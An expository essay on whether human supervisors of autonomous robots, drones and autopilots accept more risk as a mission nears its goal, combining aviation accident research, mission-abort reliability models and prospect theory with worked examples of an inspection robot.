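# Do operators accept more risk as a mission nears its goal? Goal proximity and risk in supervised autonomy

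## What the supervisor of an automated system decides, and what taking more risk means

In supervised autonomy, a machine carries out a task while a human operator watches, decides whether it should continue, and can intervene or stop it. Inspection robots, drones and airliners on autopilot work this way for at least part of a mission. Operators sometimes let a mission run on into danger when little of it remains, and pilots' slang for pressing on in bad conditions is "press-on-itis". But it is hard to establish whether people accept more risk because the goal is close, since different causes lead to the same decision to continue.

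Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, places supervised autonomy between teleoperation, where a person steers the robot from a console, and full autonomy, where the robot needs no one. Li distinguishes four levels. At the lowest, the person sets a target state and the robot adjusts itself to reach it. At the two middle levels, the robot performs whole tasks under continuous watch, first simple ones and then specialist ones. At the highest, it works largely alone and consults a human expert when necessary. As the level rises, the operator steers less, and more of the job is choosing whether to let the machine continue, intervene or abort. Intervening changes what the machine does but keeps the goal, while aborting gives up the goal to save the vehicle, the crew or other assets. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a similar choice for people who supervise AI coding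 agents.

### Continue, intervene or abort

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it autonomously explored four tunnels. The interface had an emergency stop and let operators set waypoints, which are points on the map for the robot to drive to. Each participant could intervene once per tunnel, and every tunnel included a place where the robot would fail to make progress. Novices intervened earlier than more experienced participants. Jiang and colleagues attribute the longer wait to familiarity with the robot, which let the experienced participants give it time to free itself. Waiting longer may therefore reflect better judgment rather than a greater willingness to take risks. This evidence is only suggestive because the most experienced group had just five participants.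 The stakes were also limited, since participants risked losing exploration time rather than the robot.

Radio delay gives the drone operator a similar role. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, notes that over a satellite link a second or more can pass between a command and its visible effect on the pilot's display. This delay makes continuous hand control difficult, so the aircraft largely flies itself and the pilot supervises. If the link fails for longer than a preset time, the drone begins a stored procedure, such as flying to a fixed position. One pilot described a drone that kept losing its link, turning around, regaining the link and going back to its mission, which used extra fuel. To prevent this, the pilot set the timer just short of the length of the whole mission, which almost disabled the automatic abort.

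Most interventions are less dramatic. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) asked nine pilots of medium and large drones to recall an intervention they had started themselves. Three had avoided bad weather, three had dealt with a fault the system had not yet reported, two had corrected their own input and one had avoided other aircraft.

An airline crew with the autopilot engaged can let it fly the approach, take the controls, or go around (break off the landing and climb away). The crew decides whether to go around, whether or not the autopilot is flying. *Pressing the Approach* (Berman and Dismukes, 2006), a Flight Safety Foundation article on a NASA study of 19 airline accidents, describes a Boeing 737 that came in to Burbank, California, in March 2000. At 1,000 feet above the runway, it was more than 50 knots too fast and sinking at over three times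 the desired rate. The ground-proximity system repeatedly sounded "SINK RATE" and "PULL UP". The captain landed anyway, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, went through a fence and crossed a street. Two passengers were seriously injured. The captain was handling the aircraft on the final descent, so the case illustrates the choice between continuing and aborting more than the supervision of an autopilot.

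### An inspection robot with ten segments to cover

Accidents like this one are too complicated to use for defining terms, so a simpler case helps. Suppose an operator supervises an inspection robot along a route of ten equal segments. The robot is worth 200 units and the goal, a completed inspection, is worth 100. The operator ends with 300 units if the robot reaches the end of segment ten and nothing if it is lost on the way. At the start of any segment, the operator can abort, which saves the robot for certain but forfeits the goal, leaving 200.

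Risk attitude is how a person ranks a gamble against a sure outcome when the probabilities are known. Risk perception is how likely and how large the person believes the loss to be. The acceptance threshold is the highest probability of loss at which the operator still chooses to continue. For the robot, it is simplest to calculate that probability over the whole remaining route.

The threshold is closest to what aviation researchers call risk tolerance. Hunter (2002), in *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, defines tolerance as the amount of risk a person will accept in pursuit of a goal, and observes that researchers often confuse it with risk perception. A pilot who flies into cloud may be willing to take a large risk or may believe the risk is small, and the flight path is the same either way. About 400 pilots who visited a US Federal Aviation Administration website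 completed all of Hunter's tests, which measured tolerance and perception separately. Scores on the two were only mildly related. Perception had a small correlation with the number of hazardous events the pilots reported from their own flying, while tolerance had no significant correlation. The pilots were volunteers describing themselves, but the result is evidence against assuming that every pilot who makes a dangerous flight has a high tolerance for risk.

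Researchers can measure a threshold without the confusion by stating the risk outright. Knecht and Frazier (2015) did roughly this in *Pilots' Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance Using Graphical Risk-Proxy Gradients*. Their three-page test defined risk as the chance of "significant damage to your aircraft" and used fuel cost as part of the motive for accepting it.

*Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997) explains that, in expected utility theory, a risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a lottery of equal expected value, while a risk-seeking person prefers the lottery. For the robot, the two options have equal expected value when the probability of loss over the rest of the route is one third, since a two-thirds chance of 300 is worth 200 on average. An operator whose threshold rises from 10 percent at the start of the route to 20 percent at the end accepts twice the risk but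 is still risk-averse. At a 25 percent chance of loss, this operator takes a certain 200 over continuing, even though continuing is worth 225 on average. Evidence that people accept more risk near a goal is therefore not by itself evidence that they are risk-seeking, though loose talk about reckless operators often confuses the two.

### Four reasons for carrying on at segment nine

Suppose a motor-overheating warning appears at the start of segment three, and the operator aborts the mission. On another mission, the same warning appears at the start of segment nine, and the operator lets the robot continue. What changed between the two decisions?

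An operator who aborts after a fault early in a mission but continues after the same fault near the goal may be responding only to the odds. If the fault creates a 10 percent chance of loss in each remaining segment, the robot has a 57 percent chance of being lost with eight segments left and a 19 percent chance with two left. An operator who estimates these risks correctly, and always aborts when the chance of loss exceeds one third, would abort in the first case and continue in the second. An experimenter can test this explanation by making the total risk equal in both cases. For example, a milder fault with about a 2.6 percent chance of loss per segment also gives a total risk of 19 percent over eight segments. If the operator now continues in both cases, the odds explain the original difference, and there is no need to assume that the operator's attitude toward risk changed.

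A changed attitude to risk would still appear under that test. Suppose the display gives a 40 percent chance of loss over the remaining route at both segment three and segment nine, and the operator confirms the figure each time. An operator who refuses the gamble at segment three but takes it at segment nine has reversed their ranking of the two options, although the agreed probabilities are the same. The goal may have come to matter more to the operator, or the loss less, but the choices alone don't show which. Hunter allows for the first possibility and cites a survey in which pilots said they would take more risks to get home for Thanksgiving or Christmas than to fly medicine to a remote village.

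The operator's belief may also have shifted while the willingness to gamble has not changed. After eight segments without trouble, a person may well come to think that this motor always runs hot. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, describe the same thing in flight crews, who expect a course of action to succeed because it succeeded before in somewhat similar conditions. Researchers can detect this by asking the operator to estimate the chance of loss before choosing, then comparing the estimate with the best available figure. People asked afterwards may well adjust their estimates to fit what they did. If the real chance of loss over the last two segments is 40 percent and the operator puts it at 10 percent, an observer who knows only the real figure will conclude that this person has a very high threshold. If the mistaken belief is the cause, the operator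 should abort after seeing and accepting a correct figure.

The last explanation is that the operator made no decision about the warning, because they were looking at the camera picture or mistook the tone for something else. Records of where the operator looked can help identify this, as can asking them afterwards what the warning was. A more direct check is to hold the robot still until the operator has acknowledged the warning and repeated what it means. If the operator then aborts at segment nine, they missed or misunderstood the warning in the earlier run. Having the operator only click a button would show much less, since people can dismiss a message without reading it.

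More than one of these can affect a single decision, and outside the laboratory an investigator seldom has the observations needed to separate them. After the Burbank accident, the captain said he had no idea the aircraft was going so fast. If true, this suggests that he held a wrong belief or missed a signal rather than knowingly accepted a danger. But a captain under investigation has an obvious interest in saying so.

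The distinction between risk perception and risk preference matters when choosing a remedy. Weber and Milliman found that many commuters changed their choice between trains with uncertain arrival times depending on whether the options involved gains or losses of travelling time. These commuters also changed their view of which train was riskier, and once Weber and Milliman took that into account, most commuters had kept the same preference for or against perceived risk. They argue that more realistic information about the risk can correct a faulty perception, but that changing a preference requires addressing people's emotional responses. A better display of motor temperature would do little to change the decision of an operator who already knows the odds and wants the inspection finished.

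### Near in segments and near as a share

Goal proximity is how little of the task remains, measured in either of two ways. At the start of segment nine, the robot has two segments left (absolute proximity), which is a fifth of its route (relative proximity). The two measures always change together on a single route, but routes of different lengths can match on one and differ on the other. A robot with eight segments left out of forty also has a fifth of its route to go, but with the overheating motor its chance of loss is 57 percent instead of 19. A robot with two segments left out of forty has the same 19 percent risk with only a twentieth of its route remaining.

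The odds of finishing without a loss depend on how many segments remain, because each one is another exposure to loss. If operators respond to the share of the route that remains, even when the number of segments left and the risk per segment are the same, better odds cannot be the reason. Testing this requires routes of different lengths.

### Plan continuation

The operator at segment nine appears to be showing what aviation writers call plan continuation, which means keeping to the original plan after conditions have changed enough to call for another. Orasanu and Martin found it was common among 37 accidents in which US investigators had named crew behaviour as a cause. The term describes what a crew did but doesn't explain why. Berman and Dismukes, who object to "complacency" as a label that explains nothing, use the term "plan continuation bias", which makes the cause sound known. They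 trace the bias to organisational pressure, the limits of human cognition and ambiguous information. *The Psychological Mechanisms of Pilots' Plan Continuation Errors* (2023), a review, separates three accounts of the behaviour: pilots fail to recognise the weather for what it is, their strong expectation of arriving changes how they frame the decision, or they fall back on mental shortcuts.

The term also implies that the plan should have changed. An observer who sees the robot keep moving after a warning does not know that. At a 19 percent risk, continuing was the better choice on average. Orasanu and Martin propose four contributors to such errors: crews did not recognise the cues, underestimated the risk, faced conflicting goals or failed to think through the consequences. The list could hardly include good odds as a reason for continuing, because the analysis started from accidents and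 so left out crews who continued for sound reasons and landed safely.

### Pilots aboard and operators at a distance

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from people who were aboard the aircraft they were risking. They could lose their own lives, so the robot's 200 units poorly represent their potential loss. Hobbs points out that pilots aboard can count an emergency landing as a success if everyone walks away, even if the aircraft is damaged. When nobody is aboard, the remote pilot can also use a parachute or deliberately crash the aircraft in a safe place, and the danger is to people on the ground and in other aircraft.

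Joslin, in *Remote pilots and ‘shared fates’*, thinks that not sharing the aircraft's fate can make remote pilots bolder. Joslin quotes flippant remarks from the transcripts of US military drone accidents, and reports that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when their control station reproduces the aircraft's motion. Neither point is conclusive. Accident transcripts don't show how remote pilots talk on flights that end well, and a moving seat gives pilots information about the aircraft as well as reminding them of danger, so it may change their perception without changing their attitude. Accident rates don't settle the question either. In 2015 the US Air Force lost MQ-9 drones at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, against 0.41 for its manned aircraft, but Hobbs attributes the generally worse record of drones partly to uncertified components, missing backup systems and badly designed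 controls. Hobbs considers it an open question whether the lack of a shared fate affects decisions.

The loss of direct sensation is better documented. A remote pilot cannot hear hail, feel turbulence or smell smoke, and Hobbs mentions one who was apparently unaware that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. When remote operators persist, a missed warning is therefore a more serious alternative explanation than it is for onboard pilots.

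Remote operators also have less certain control than crews aboard. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation observes that crews aboard know they can normally take over from the automation and fly the aircraft to the ground. A remote operator depends on a link that may fail, and Hobbs warns that when a drone will fly on for a long time after losing its link, any command could be the last to reach it. The inspection robot's abort always works, but a real one may fail, and an operator who doubts that the machine can still get back safely has less reason to abort.

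## When it is right to accept more risk near the end

Operators may be right to accept some of the extra risk they take near a goal. We can estimate how much by working out what an operator who cared only about expected value would do.

### Danger in every segment

The inspection robot's operator ends with 300 units after a completed route, 200 after an abort and nothing after a loss. If n segments remain and each carries a probability h of loss, the robot reaches the end with probability (1 − h)^n. Continuing therefore yields 300 × (1 − h)^n units on average. The operator should continue as long as this is at least 200, which means h must not exceed 1 − (2/3)^(1/n). This limit rises from about 4.0 percent with ten segments left to 7.8 percent with five, 18 percent with two and 33 percent with one.

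The acceptable danger per segment grows about eightfold along the route, but the operator has not become bolder, because the acceptable risk over the whole remaining route stays at one third. An experimenter who recorded only the danger per segment, or the corresponding motor temperature, would see a steep rise and might well attribute it to excitement about the finish.

With the overheating motor, at 10 percent per segment, the total risk is 34 percent with four segments left and 27 percent with three. The operator should therefore abort at the start of segment seven but continue at the start of segment eight. Going part of the way and then aborting exposes the robot to the danger without reaching the goal.

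The figure of one third depends on the stakes, because it is the value of the goal (100) divided by the value of everything at stake (300). If people were aboard and their lives and the vehicle together counted for 10,000 units instead of 200, the acceptable total risk would be about 1 percent. The acceptable risk per segment would be roughly 0.1 percent with ten segments left and 1 percent with one. Someone with more to lose should be far more cautious at every point, but the acceptable risk per segment still rises tenfold.

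This reasoning assumes that the operator will learn nothing more on the way. Suppose that ten segments remain, a warning has an even chance of being false, and a real fault brings a 12 percent chance of loss per segment. Driving to the end carries a 36 percent risk of loss, which is too much. But if one more segment will reveal whether the fault is real, continuing is worth 238 units on average, because the operator can still abort after finding out. Such information is most valuable when a long and dangerous route remains, so it justifies accepting more risk far from the goal and cannot explain an increase in accepted risk near it.

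### A single danger on a safe route

Now suppose that the only danger is one flooded stretch directly ahead. The operator should cross if the chance of loss is at most 33 percent, whether the vehicle has completed one segment or nine, because the segments beyond the water add no risk. If operators accept a higher chance of loss after nine segments than after one in this situation, better odds cannot be the reason.

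Many real dangers lie between these extremes. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* reports an exploratory analysis of errors by AI coding agents. Models that let past incidents affect the chance of new ones predicted errors better than models that did not. If incidents cluster, h is not constant, and the distance left matters much less when the danger fades quickly. Suppose a fault brings a 20 percent chance of loss in the next segment, 10 percent in the one after, and so on, halving each time. The total risk is 35 percent with ten segments left and 28 percent with two. If the danger stayed at 20 percent per segment, the totals would be 89 and 36 percent.

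### When turning back is dangerous too

The example so far assumes that aborting always succeeds. Suppose instead that the robot has to drive back over the ground it has covered, with a 2 percent chance of loss in each segment. After one segment, aborting is worth 196 units on average, and the operator should accept up to about a 35 percent chance of loss in the flooded stretch. After nine segments, aborting is worth only 167 units, and the threshold rises to about 44 percent. The acceptable risk increases with progress even though the flooded stretch is the only danger ahead in both cases.

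This robot leaves the route at the far end if it succeeds, but a drone usually has to come home whether or not it succeeds. If the robot also had to drive back over all ten segments, and losing it on the way back forfeited the inspection, a successful crossing would be worth 245 units rather than 300. The thresholds would drop to 20 percent after one segment and 32 percent after nine.

| Segments left | Danger in every segment: acceptable chance per segment | Single event, safe return | Single event, dangerous return only after an abort | Single event, dangerous return in any case |
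|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.4% | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 33% | 40% | 26% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 44% | 32% |

A fault inside the machine makes the return even more dangerous, because the fault is still there on the way back. If the overheating motor creates a 10 percent chance of losing the robot on each segment in either direction, and the robot can leave at the far end as before, aborting is slightly better after three segments (146 units against 143), but continuing is clearly better after four (159 against 131). The operator should therefore stop considering an abort from segment five onward, rather than from segment eight.

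### Supplies that lose their value on arrival

Operators should use battery charge, coolant or ammunition more freely towards the end of a mission if it will be useless afterwards, because there is less to save it for (the end-of-horizon effect). For example, suppose a robot carries one canister of coolant, which removes the danger from a single episode of overheating. A minor episode carries a 5 percent chance of loss. A serious one carries a 30 percent chance and occurs in a tenth of segments. If a minor episode comes in segment two, the operator should keep the canister, because there is a 57 percent chance of a serious episode in the remaining eight segments. In segment ten, the last, the operator should use it even on a minor episode.

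Klinger and Brown put the question in mathematical form in 1968 with the bomber problem, which Bartroff, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn (2010) take up in *The Spend-It-All Region and Small Time Results for the Continuous Bomber Problem*. An aircraft has an amount x of ammunition and a time t left to fly, and enemies appear at random. If it spends an amount y on an enemy, it survives with probability 1 − v·e^(−y), where v is the chance that an enemy still in action destroys the aircraft. Klinger and Brown conjectured that, for a given amount of ammunition, the best amount to spend on the next enemy never falls as the remaining time shrinks. Later authors proved this, first for ammunition in whole units and then for a continuous supply.

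An aircraft close enough to its destination should fire all its remaining ammunition at the next enemy. Bartroff and his co-authors found that, when v is 1, it should do this if its ammunition x is no more than ln(1 + 1/t), where t is the flight time left, measured in average gaps between enemies. The limit is about 0.7 units with one gap left to fly and 2.4 units with a tenth of a gap left. One unit cuts an enemy's chance of survival to 37 percent. *A Proof of the Bomber Problem's Spend-It-All Conjecture* (Bartroff, 2011) completed the proof for other values of v. However short the remaining flight, an aircraft with a large enough stock should still hold some back.

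Intuition is unreliable in such problems. Klinger and Brown also thought that an aircraft with more missiles should never fire fewer at the next enemy. In *41 Counterexamples to property (B) of the discrete time bomber problem*, Kamihigashi (2017) computed exact solutions for nearly a million pairs of parameter values and found 41 exceptions. In one of them, which Weber quotes in *Unsolved Problems in OR*, an aircraft with six steps to go should fire 17 missiles if it has 87, but 16 if it has 88.

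Unlike spent ammunition, the robot will still be worth 200 units tomorrow. The end-of-horizon effect therefore justifies running down the battery near the end but not wrecking the robot, unless its owner was about to scrap it. A risk budget, the total probability of loss allowed for a mission, is harder to classify because the unused part expires on arrival, but using it endangers the robot, which would keep its value after the mission.

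### What the theory of mission aborts proves

Karimi, Tavangar and Finkelstein (2025), in *New Optimal Mission Abort Policies for Coherent Systems Using Signature*, trace the reliability engineering literature on when to abort a mission to a 2009 paper by Myers. Their own rule is to abort as soon as a set number of components have failed, however little of the mission remains. Other rules apply only up to a set time. In *Mission abort policy balancing the uncompleted mission penalty and system loss risk* (2018), the operator aborts if a given number of shocks occur before that time and ignores the shock count afterwards.

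*Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) gives an example in which two servers run the same 100-hour computation while hackers attack each of them once every 50 hours on average. Either server can complete the job alone. Each has a 70 percent chance of surviving its first attack, and the chance falls with each later attack. To abort, a server transfers its data to safe storage, which takes 0.8 hours for every hour already worked. Attacks continue at half the usual rate during the transfer. The loss from corrupted data on one server is 90 percent of the loss from failure of the whole job.

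The best policy of this type is to abort after the first attack, but only if it comes within about the first 26 hours. By hour 40, a transfer would take 32 hours, and the server might as well use that time to continue the job. Slower transfers shorten the period in which aborting is right, while more serious data losses lengthen it. Levitin and Finkelstein chose the form of the rule in advance and searched for its best settings, so a different kind of rule might do better. They also assume that the servers detect every attack, but an operator with a poor camera picture can't count on detecting every problem.

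Sun, Hu and Ye (2025), in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, proved that a cut-off can follow from the costs and risks themselves. In their model, a machine is healthy, defective or failed, and the operator must infer a defect from unreliable signals. Let C_s be the cost of losing the machine and C_m the cost of not completing the mission. The expected cost of continuing to the end is (C_s + C_m) times the probability of failure before the machine is safely home. The expected cost of aborting is C_m, which is certain, plus C_s times the probability of failure during the rescue. For the robot with a safe return, these expressions give the one-third threshold again.

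For a machine in any given condition, the cost of continuing falls as the mission goes on, because less time remains in which to fail. The cost of aborting does not fall if the rescue never gets shorter. Once continuing to the end costs no more than aborting, whatever the machine's condition, that remains true for the rest of the mission, so no later warning can justify an abort. Yang, Sun and Ye had already reached a similar result in *Designing mission abort strategies based on early-warning information* for a machine whose condition the operator can observe.

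The proof by Sun and colleagues assumes that a defective machine's failure rate never falls with time and always exceeds that of a healthy one. Without this assumption, they cannot guarantee a cut-off before the end of the mission. They also assume that the rescue time never shrinks, which rules out a drone whose last site is closer to base than the one before. Finally, they assume that aborting doesn't change the process of failure. That is reasonable for a cracked rotor, which stays with the drone whichever way it flies, but not for a thunderstorm over the destination, which a pilot can escape by turning round. The theorem is therefore not a general justification for continuing into bad weather just because the airport is near.

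Before the cut-off, it can be right to abort with a moderate fault and continue with a severe one. Suppose a moderate fault leaves the robot a 90 percent chance of getting back and a 55 percent chance of finishing. Aborting is then worth 180 units and continuing 165. A severe fault leaves a 10 percent chance of getting back and an 8 percent chance of finishing, so aborting is worth 20 units and continuing 24. An operator who continued with the severe fault would look reckless to an observer, even though the robot would probably be lost either way.

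Sun and colleagues tested their optimal policy on a simulated drone that inspects power lines 8 kilometres from its base. They set the failure rates well above realistic levels to make differences between policies visible. Under their policy, the drone completed 68.1 percent of 10,000 missions and crashed or otherwise failed in 18.8 percent. Under a simpler rule, which aborts once enough warnings arrive within a set period, the figures were 66.8 and 19.8 percent. When failures followed a less regular pattern, the gap in completed missions widened to 68.8 percent against 62.1 percent, and the simpler rule again lost more drones. Aborting at every apparent defect was therefore not safer. However, the optimal policy also makes better use of the warning signals, so the late cut-off does not explain all of the improvement.

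### Goals that pay in parts, and second attempts

In a systematic review, Rodrigues, Cavalcante and colleagues (2023) found that most of these models concern one machine with one target. When a mission earns its value gradually, it is right to accept less risk near the end. If the robot transmits its findings as it goes, and each segment's findings are worth 10 units, only 10 units of the goal are still at stake at the start of segment ten. With a safe return, the threshold for a single danger falls from 33 percent at the start of the route to about 5 percent.

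The same thing happens in an extension by Sun and colleagues, in which a drone carries out three tasks in a row. The penalties for failing them are 500, 300 and 200 units, and the drone is worth 2,000. Aborting forfeits only the unfinished tasks. Leaving aside repairs and danger on the way back, these figures imply a threshold of 33 percent before the first task, 20 percent before the second and 9 percent before the third. Even an operator who accepted the same risk throughout would be accepting too much by the end.

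The chance of a second attempt lowers the threshold too, because an abort then only postpones the goal. *Optimal Abort Rules for Multiattempt Missions* covers missions of this kind. If the robot is sure to succeed on a second attempt, but with a loss of 5 units for every segment it has to repeat, the operator should accept a risk of less than 2 percent after one segment and a risk of 15 percent after nine. Repeating segments is a future loss, so the operator is right to count it and is not just reluctant to waste work already done. This reason for continuing disappears when earlier work still counts after an abort, as in the missions that Wei, Zhao and Cheng study in *An optimal joint predictive maintenance and mission abort policy*.

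### An experiment in which only progress varies

To test whether goal proximity itself changes the acceptance threshold, an experimenter has to hold constant the risk ahead, the risk and resources involved in returning, and the value of what an abort saves. The flooded stretch is the simplest way to do this. The robot reaches it after either one segment or nine, with a stated chance of loss. There is no other danger, and the return is safe from both places. In either case, an abort keeps 200 units and forfeits 100, with no payment along the way and no second attempt. The operator has no supplies to use up and will get no new information. The experimenter can then vary the stated chance to find the highest one each operator accepts at each place.

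The comparison depends on the difference between an operator's two thresholds, so it works even if the operator does not maximise expected value. A cautious operator who values each outcome by its square root, for example, would accept a risk of about 18 percent instead of 33, but would accept the same 18 percent at both places.

Time is harder to hold constant. An operator at segment nine will finish sooner than one at an earlier segment, and someone who wants to go home has good reason to prefer that. The experimenter could keep everyone until a fixed hour regardless of their choices, or could compare robots that each have two segments left, one on a route of ten segments and the other on a route of forty. The operator has put more work into the longer route, so the second design also needs a control for sunk effort. If the threshold still rises with all of this held constant, the most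 likely explanations are that proximity changes how people judge the stated odds or how they value the outcomes. For example, they may treat a missed goal as a loss, as prospect theory would suggest.

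## The goal as the point from which losses are counted

At the flooded stretch, an operator who maximises expected value has no reason to accept more risk after nine segments than after one. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, may provide a psychological reason. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and later researchers proposed that a goal can be that point. An operator whose reference point is the finished inspection sees an abort as a loss and may gamble to avoid it. But this explains a change during the mission only if the operator had a different reference point earlier.

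### How a goal turns a shortfall into a loss

Prospect theory centers on a value function, and Collins describes its main properties in *The value function*. People value changes from a reference point rather than final totals. They weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity), so people tend to be cautious when choosing among gains and to gamble when choosing among losses. In the usual formula, a gain of x units has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x units has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these constants in 1992 from people's choices between gambles. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, but the robot example can omit them because they depend on the odds and not on the distance covered.

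Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argue that goals inherit the properties of this function. They start from the premise that a goal divides outcomes into successes and failures. In one of their problems, which Collins retells in *Reference dependence*, Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day both stop, exhausted, after 35. Sally's goal was 31 and Trish's was 39, so Sally is pleased and Trish is disappointed. Both did ten more than usual, so they cannot be judging the result only by what they normally do.

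If falling short counts as a loss, loss aversion should make missing the goal by four sit-ups hurt more than beating it by four pleases. Diminishing sensitivity should make the 39th sit-up matter more to Trish than the 31st, because the value function is steepest near the reference point. Heath and colleagues present evidence for both properties and use them to explain earlier findings about effort and persistence. Applying these properties to an abort decision requires a further inference, that someone who faces a certain shortfall and feels it as a loss should be drawn to a gamble that might remove it, even at the risk of a much larger loss.

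Larrick, Heath and Wu tested that step in 2009, in three experiments on negotiation and decision making. They told some participants to do their best and gave others a specific, challenging goal. Those with the specific goal took more risks in both kinds of task. This is good evidence that having a goal can increase risk-taking, but the experiments compared a demanding goal with a vague one, whereas an operator has the same goal at segment three and at segment nine.

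### The robot from different reference points

Suppose the inspection robot's operator counts gains and losses from "robot safe, goal not reached", which is worth 200 units. Aborting then changes nothing. Finishing is a gain of 100, with a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. Losing the robot is a loss of 200, with a value of −2.25 × 200^0.88, or about −238. If p is the chance of loss, the operator continues as long as 57.5 × (1 − p) is at least 238 × p, so the highest chance of loss the operator accepts is about 19 percent.

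Now suppose the operator counts from "goal reached", which is worth 300. Finishing brings no gain, an abort is a loss of 100 and a wrecked robot is a loss of 300. The factor of 2.25 applies to both losses, so it cancels out. The threshold is (1/3)^0.88, or 38 percent, slightly above the expected-value threshold of 33 percent. An operator who already regards the robot as lost, and counts from "everything lost", treats both finishing and aborting as gains. Their threshold is 1 − (2/3)^0.88, or 30 percent.

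| Operator counts from | Goal reached | Abort | Robot lost | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything lost (0 units) | +300 | +200 | 0 | 30% |
| Robot safe, goal not reached (200) | +100 | 0 | −200 | 19% |
| Halfway between safe and finished (250) | +50 | −50 | −250 | 32% |
| Goal reached (300) | 0 | −100 | −300 | 38% |

Most of the difference between 19 and 38 percent comes from loss aversion. Without it, an operator who counts from the safe robot would have a threshold of 35 percent, and moving the reference point to the goal would add only three percentage points. Psychologists dispute how general loss aversion is. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, review cases in which people were more sensitive to positive outcomes than to negative ones. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, argue that people who feel good about the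 reference point are often loss-averse, while people who feel bad about it often give more weight to gains. If the operator counts from the safe robot but gives gains twice the weight of losses, the threshold is 52 percent. An operator who came to dislike the idea of an unfinished inspection could therefore take much more risk even if the reference point stayed the same.

These calculations don't include the distance to the goal. The flooded stretch has the same three possible outcomes after one segment as after nine, so an operator who adopts the finished inspection as the reference point at launch has a threshold of 38 percent throughout the mission. The threshold rises from 19 to 38 percent only if the operator starts by counting losses from the safe robot and ends by counting them from the finished inspection.

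Distance to the goal does matter if the robot earns 10 units with each segment instead of 100 at the end. At the start of segment ten, an operator who counts losses from the completed inspection then sees an abort as a loss of 10 units and a wrecked robot as a loss of 210. Their threshold is about 7 percent, down from 38 percent at the start of the route. That is close to the 5 percent threshold based on expected value, so counting losses from the goal does not make this operator reckless near the end.

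### What might move the reference point

In his survey of where reference points come from, Collins lists the status quo, recent consumption, goals and recent expectations. Progress most plausibly matters through expectations. Suppose each segment normally carries a 4 percent chance of loss, and the operator counts losses from the average outcome they expect if the robot carries on. At launch the robot has a 66 percent chance of finishing, so the reference point is 199 units. At the start of segment nine the chance is 92 percent and the reference point is 276. If a flooded stretch then appears and is the only danger left, the threshold is 35 percent, compared with 19 percent for the same stretch at launch.

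This result holds only if the operator still counts losses from the old expectation after seeing the water. An operator who lowers their expectation at once also lowers the reference point, and may accept no more risk than at launch. A danger that appears suddenly, with a decision due in seconds, should therefore have a larger effect than one that builds up over an hour.

Some evidence from financial decisions suggests that expectations work like this. *When a Gain Becomes a Loss* combines experiments with a survey of 4,606 people about their investments. People who are optimistic about their future wealth can treat a guaranteed gain as a loss because it is less than they expected, and then choose riskier options. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments, since people who expect their assets to grow may choose shares over bonds simply because they think shares will pay more. In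 the terms used for operators, that would be a difference in risk perception.

Kivetz, in *The Effects of Effort and Intrinsic Motivation on Risky Choice*, suggests that expectations can also come from effort. People who have to work for a reward come to expect one, and that expectation then affects their choices through the value function. Kivetz tested this in five studies of loyalty programmes. If something similar happens to operators, their reference point might move because they have worked for a long time, regardless of how much of the route remains.

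Research on motivation suggests that people change the point from which they measure progress. *Stuck in the middle* (2011) reports that motivation can be high at the beginning and near the end of a task, and lower about halfway. The explanation is that people judge a step by how much difference it seems to make. In a mission of ten segments, the second doubles the work the robot has done and the ninth halves the work left, but the sixth adds only a fifth to the work done and removes only a fifth of the work left. Brendl, one of the researchers, explains in Kellogg Insight's *Mastering Motivation* that perceived progress depends on whether people look at how far they have to go or how much they have accomplished.

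How an operator measures progress and what the operator counts as a loss are separate judgments, although a switch of attention from the start to the finish could easily change both. An operator may measure progress by the two segments left and still regard getting the robot home as the outcome to protect. Higgins and colleagues also suggest that people can use several reference points at once, in which case the operator might feel an abort both as a robot saved and as an inspection missed. To show that progress moves the reference point for gains and losses, researchers would have to ask operators at different distances from the goal how they would feel about an abort, or infer the reference point from their choices at several stated levels of risk.

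### When only a gamble can reach the goal

Other theories explain risk-taking near a goal without loss aversion. The psychologist Lola Lopes proposed in the 1980s that people judge a gamble by how good or bad its outcomes are and, separately, by how likely it is to reach their aspiration level, the result they want or need. Suppose the operator values reaching this level at an extra 100 units. If the aspiration is a finished inspection, success is worth 400 units instead of 300 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. If the aspiration is only to bring the robot home, aborting and succeeding both earn the extra 100 units, and the threshold falls to 25 percent. As with the reference point, distance has an effect only if progress changes the aspiration, for example from "bring it back" to "get it done".

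Biologists reached a similar idea by studying foraging. A small bird needs a minimum amount of energy to survive the night. Under the energy-budget rule, it should use a steady source of food if that will provide enough, and otherwise try a more variable one, even if the average yield is the same. Animals follow this rule inconsistently in experiments, according to the review in Jarecki and Rieskamp's *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*.

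An example from Jarecki and Rieskamp shows how the rule treats nearness. A player needs 14 points from two choices. The safer option gives 7 points with 80 percent probability and otherwise 4. The riskier one gives 10 points with 60 percent probability and otherwise 1. Both average 6.4 points. A player who has 10 points after the first choice needs only 4 more, which the safer option guarantees. A player who has 4 points needs 10 more, which only the riskier option can provide. With the same number of choices left, the player nearer the goal should be more cautious.

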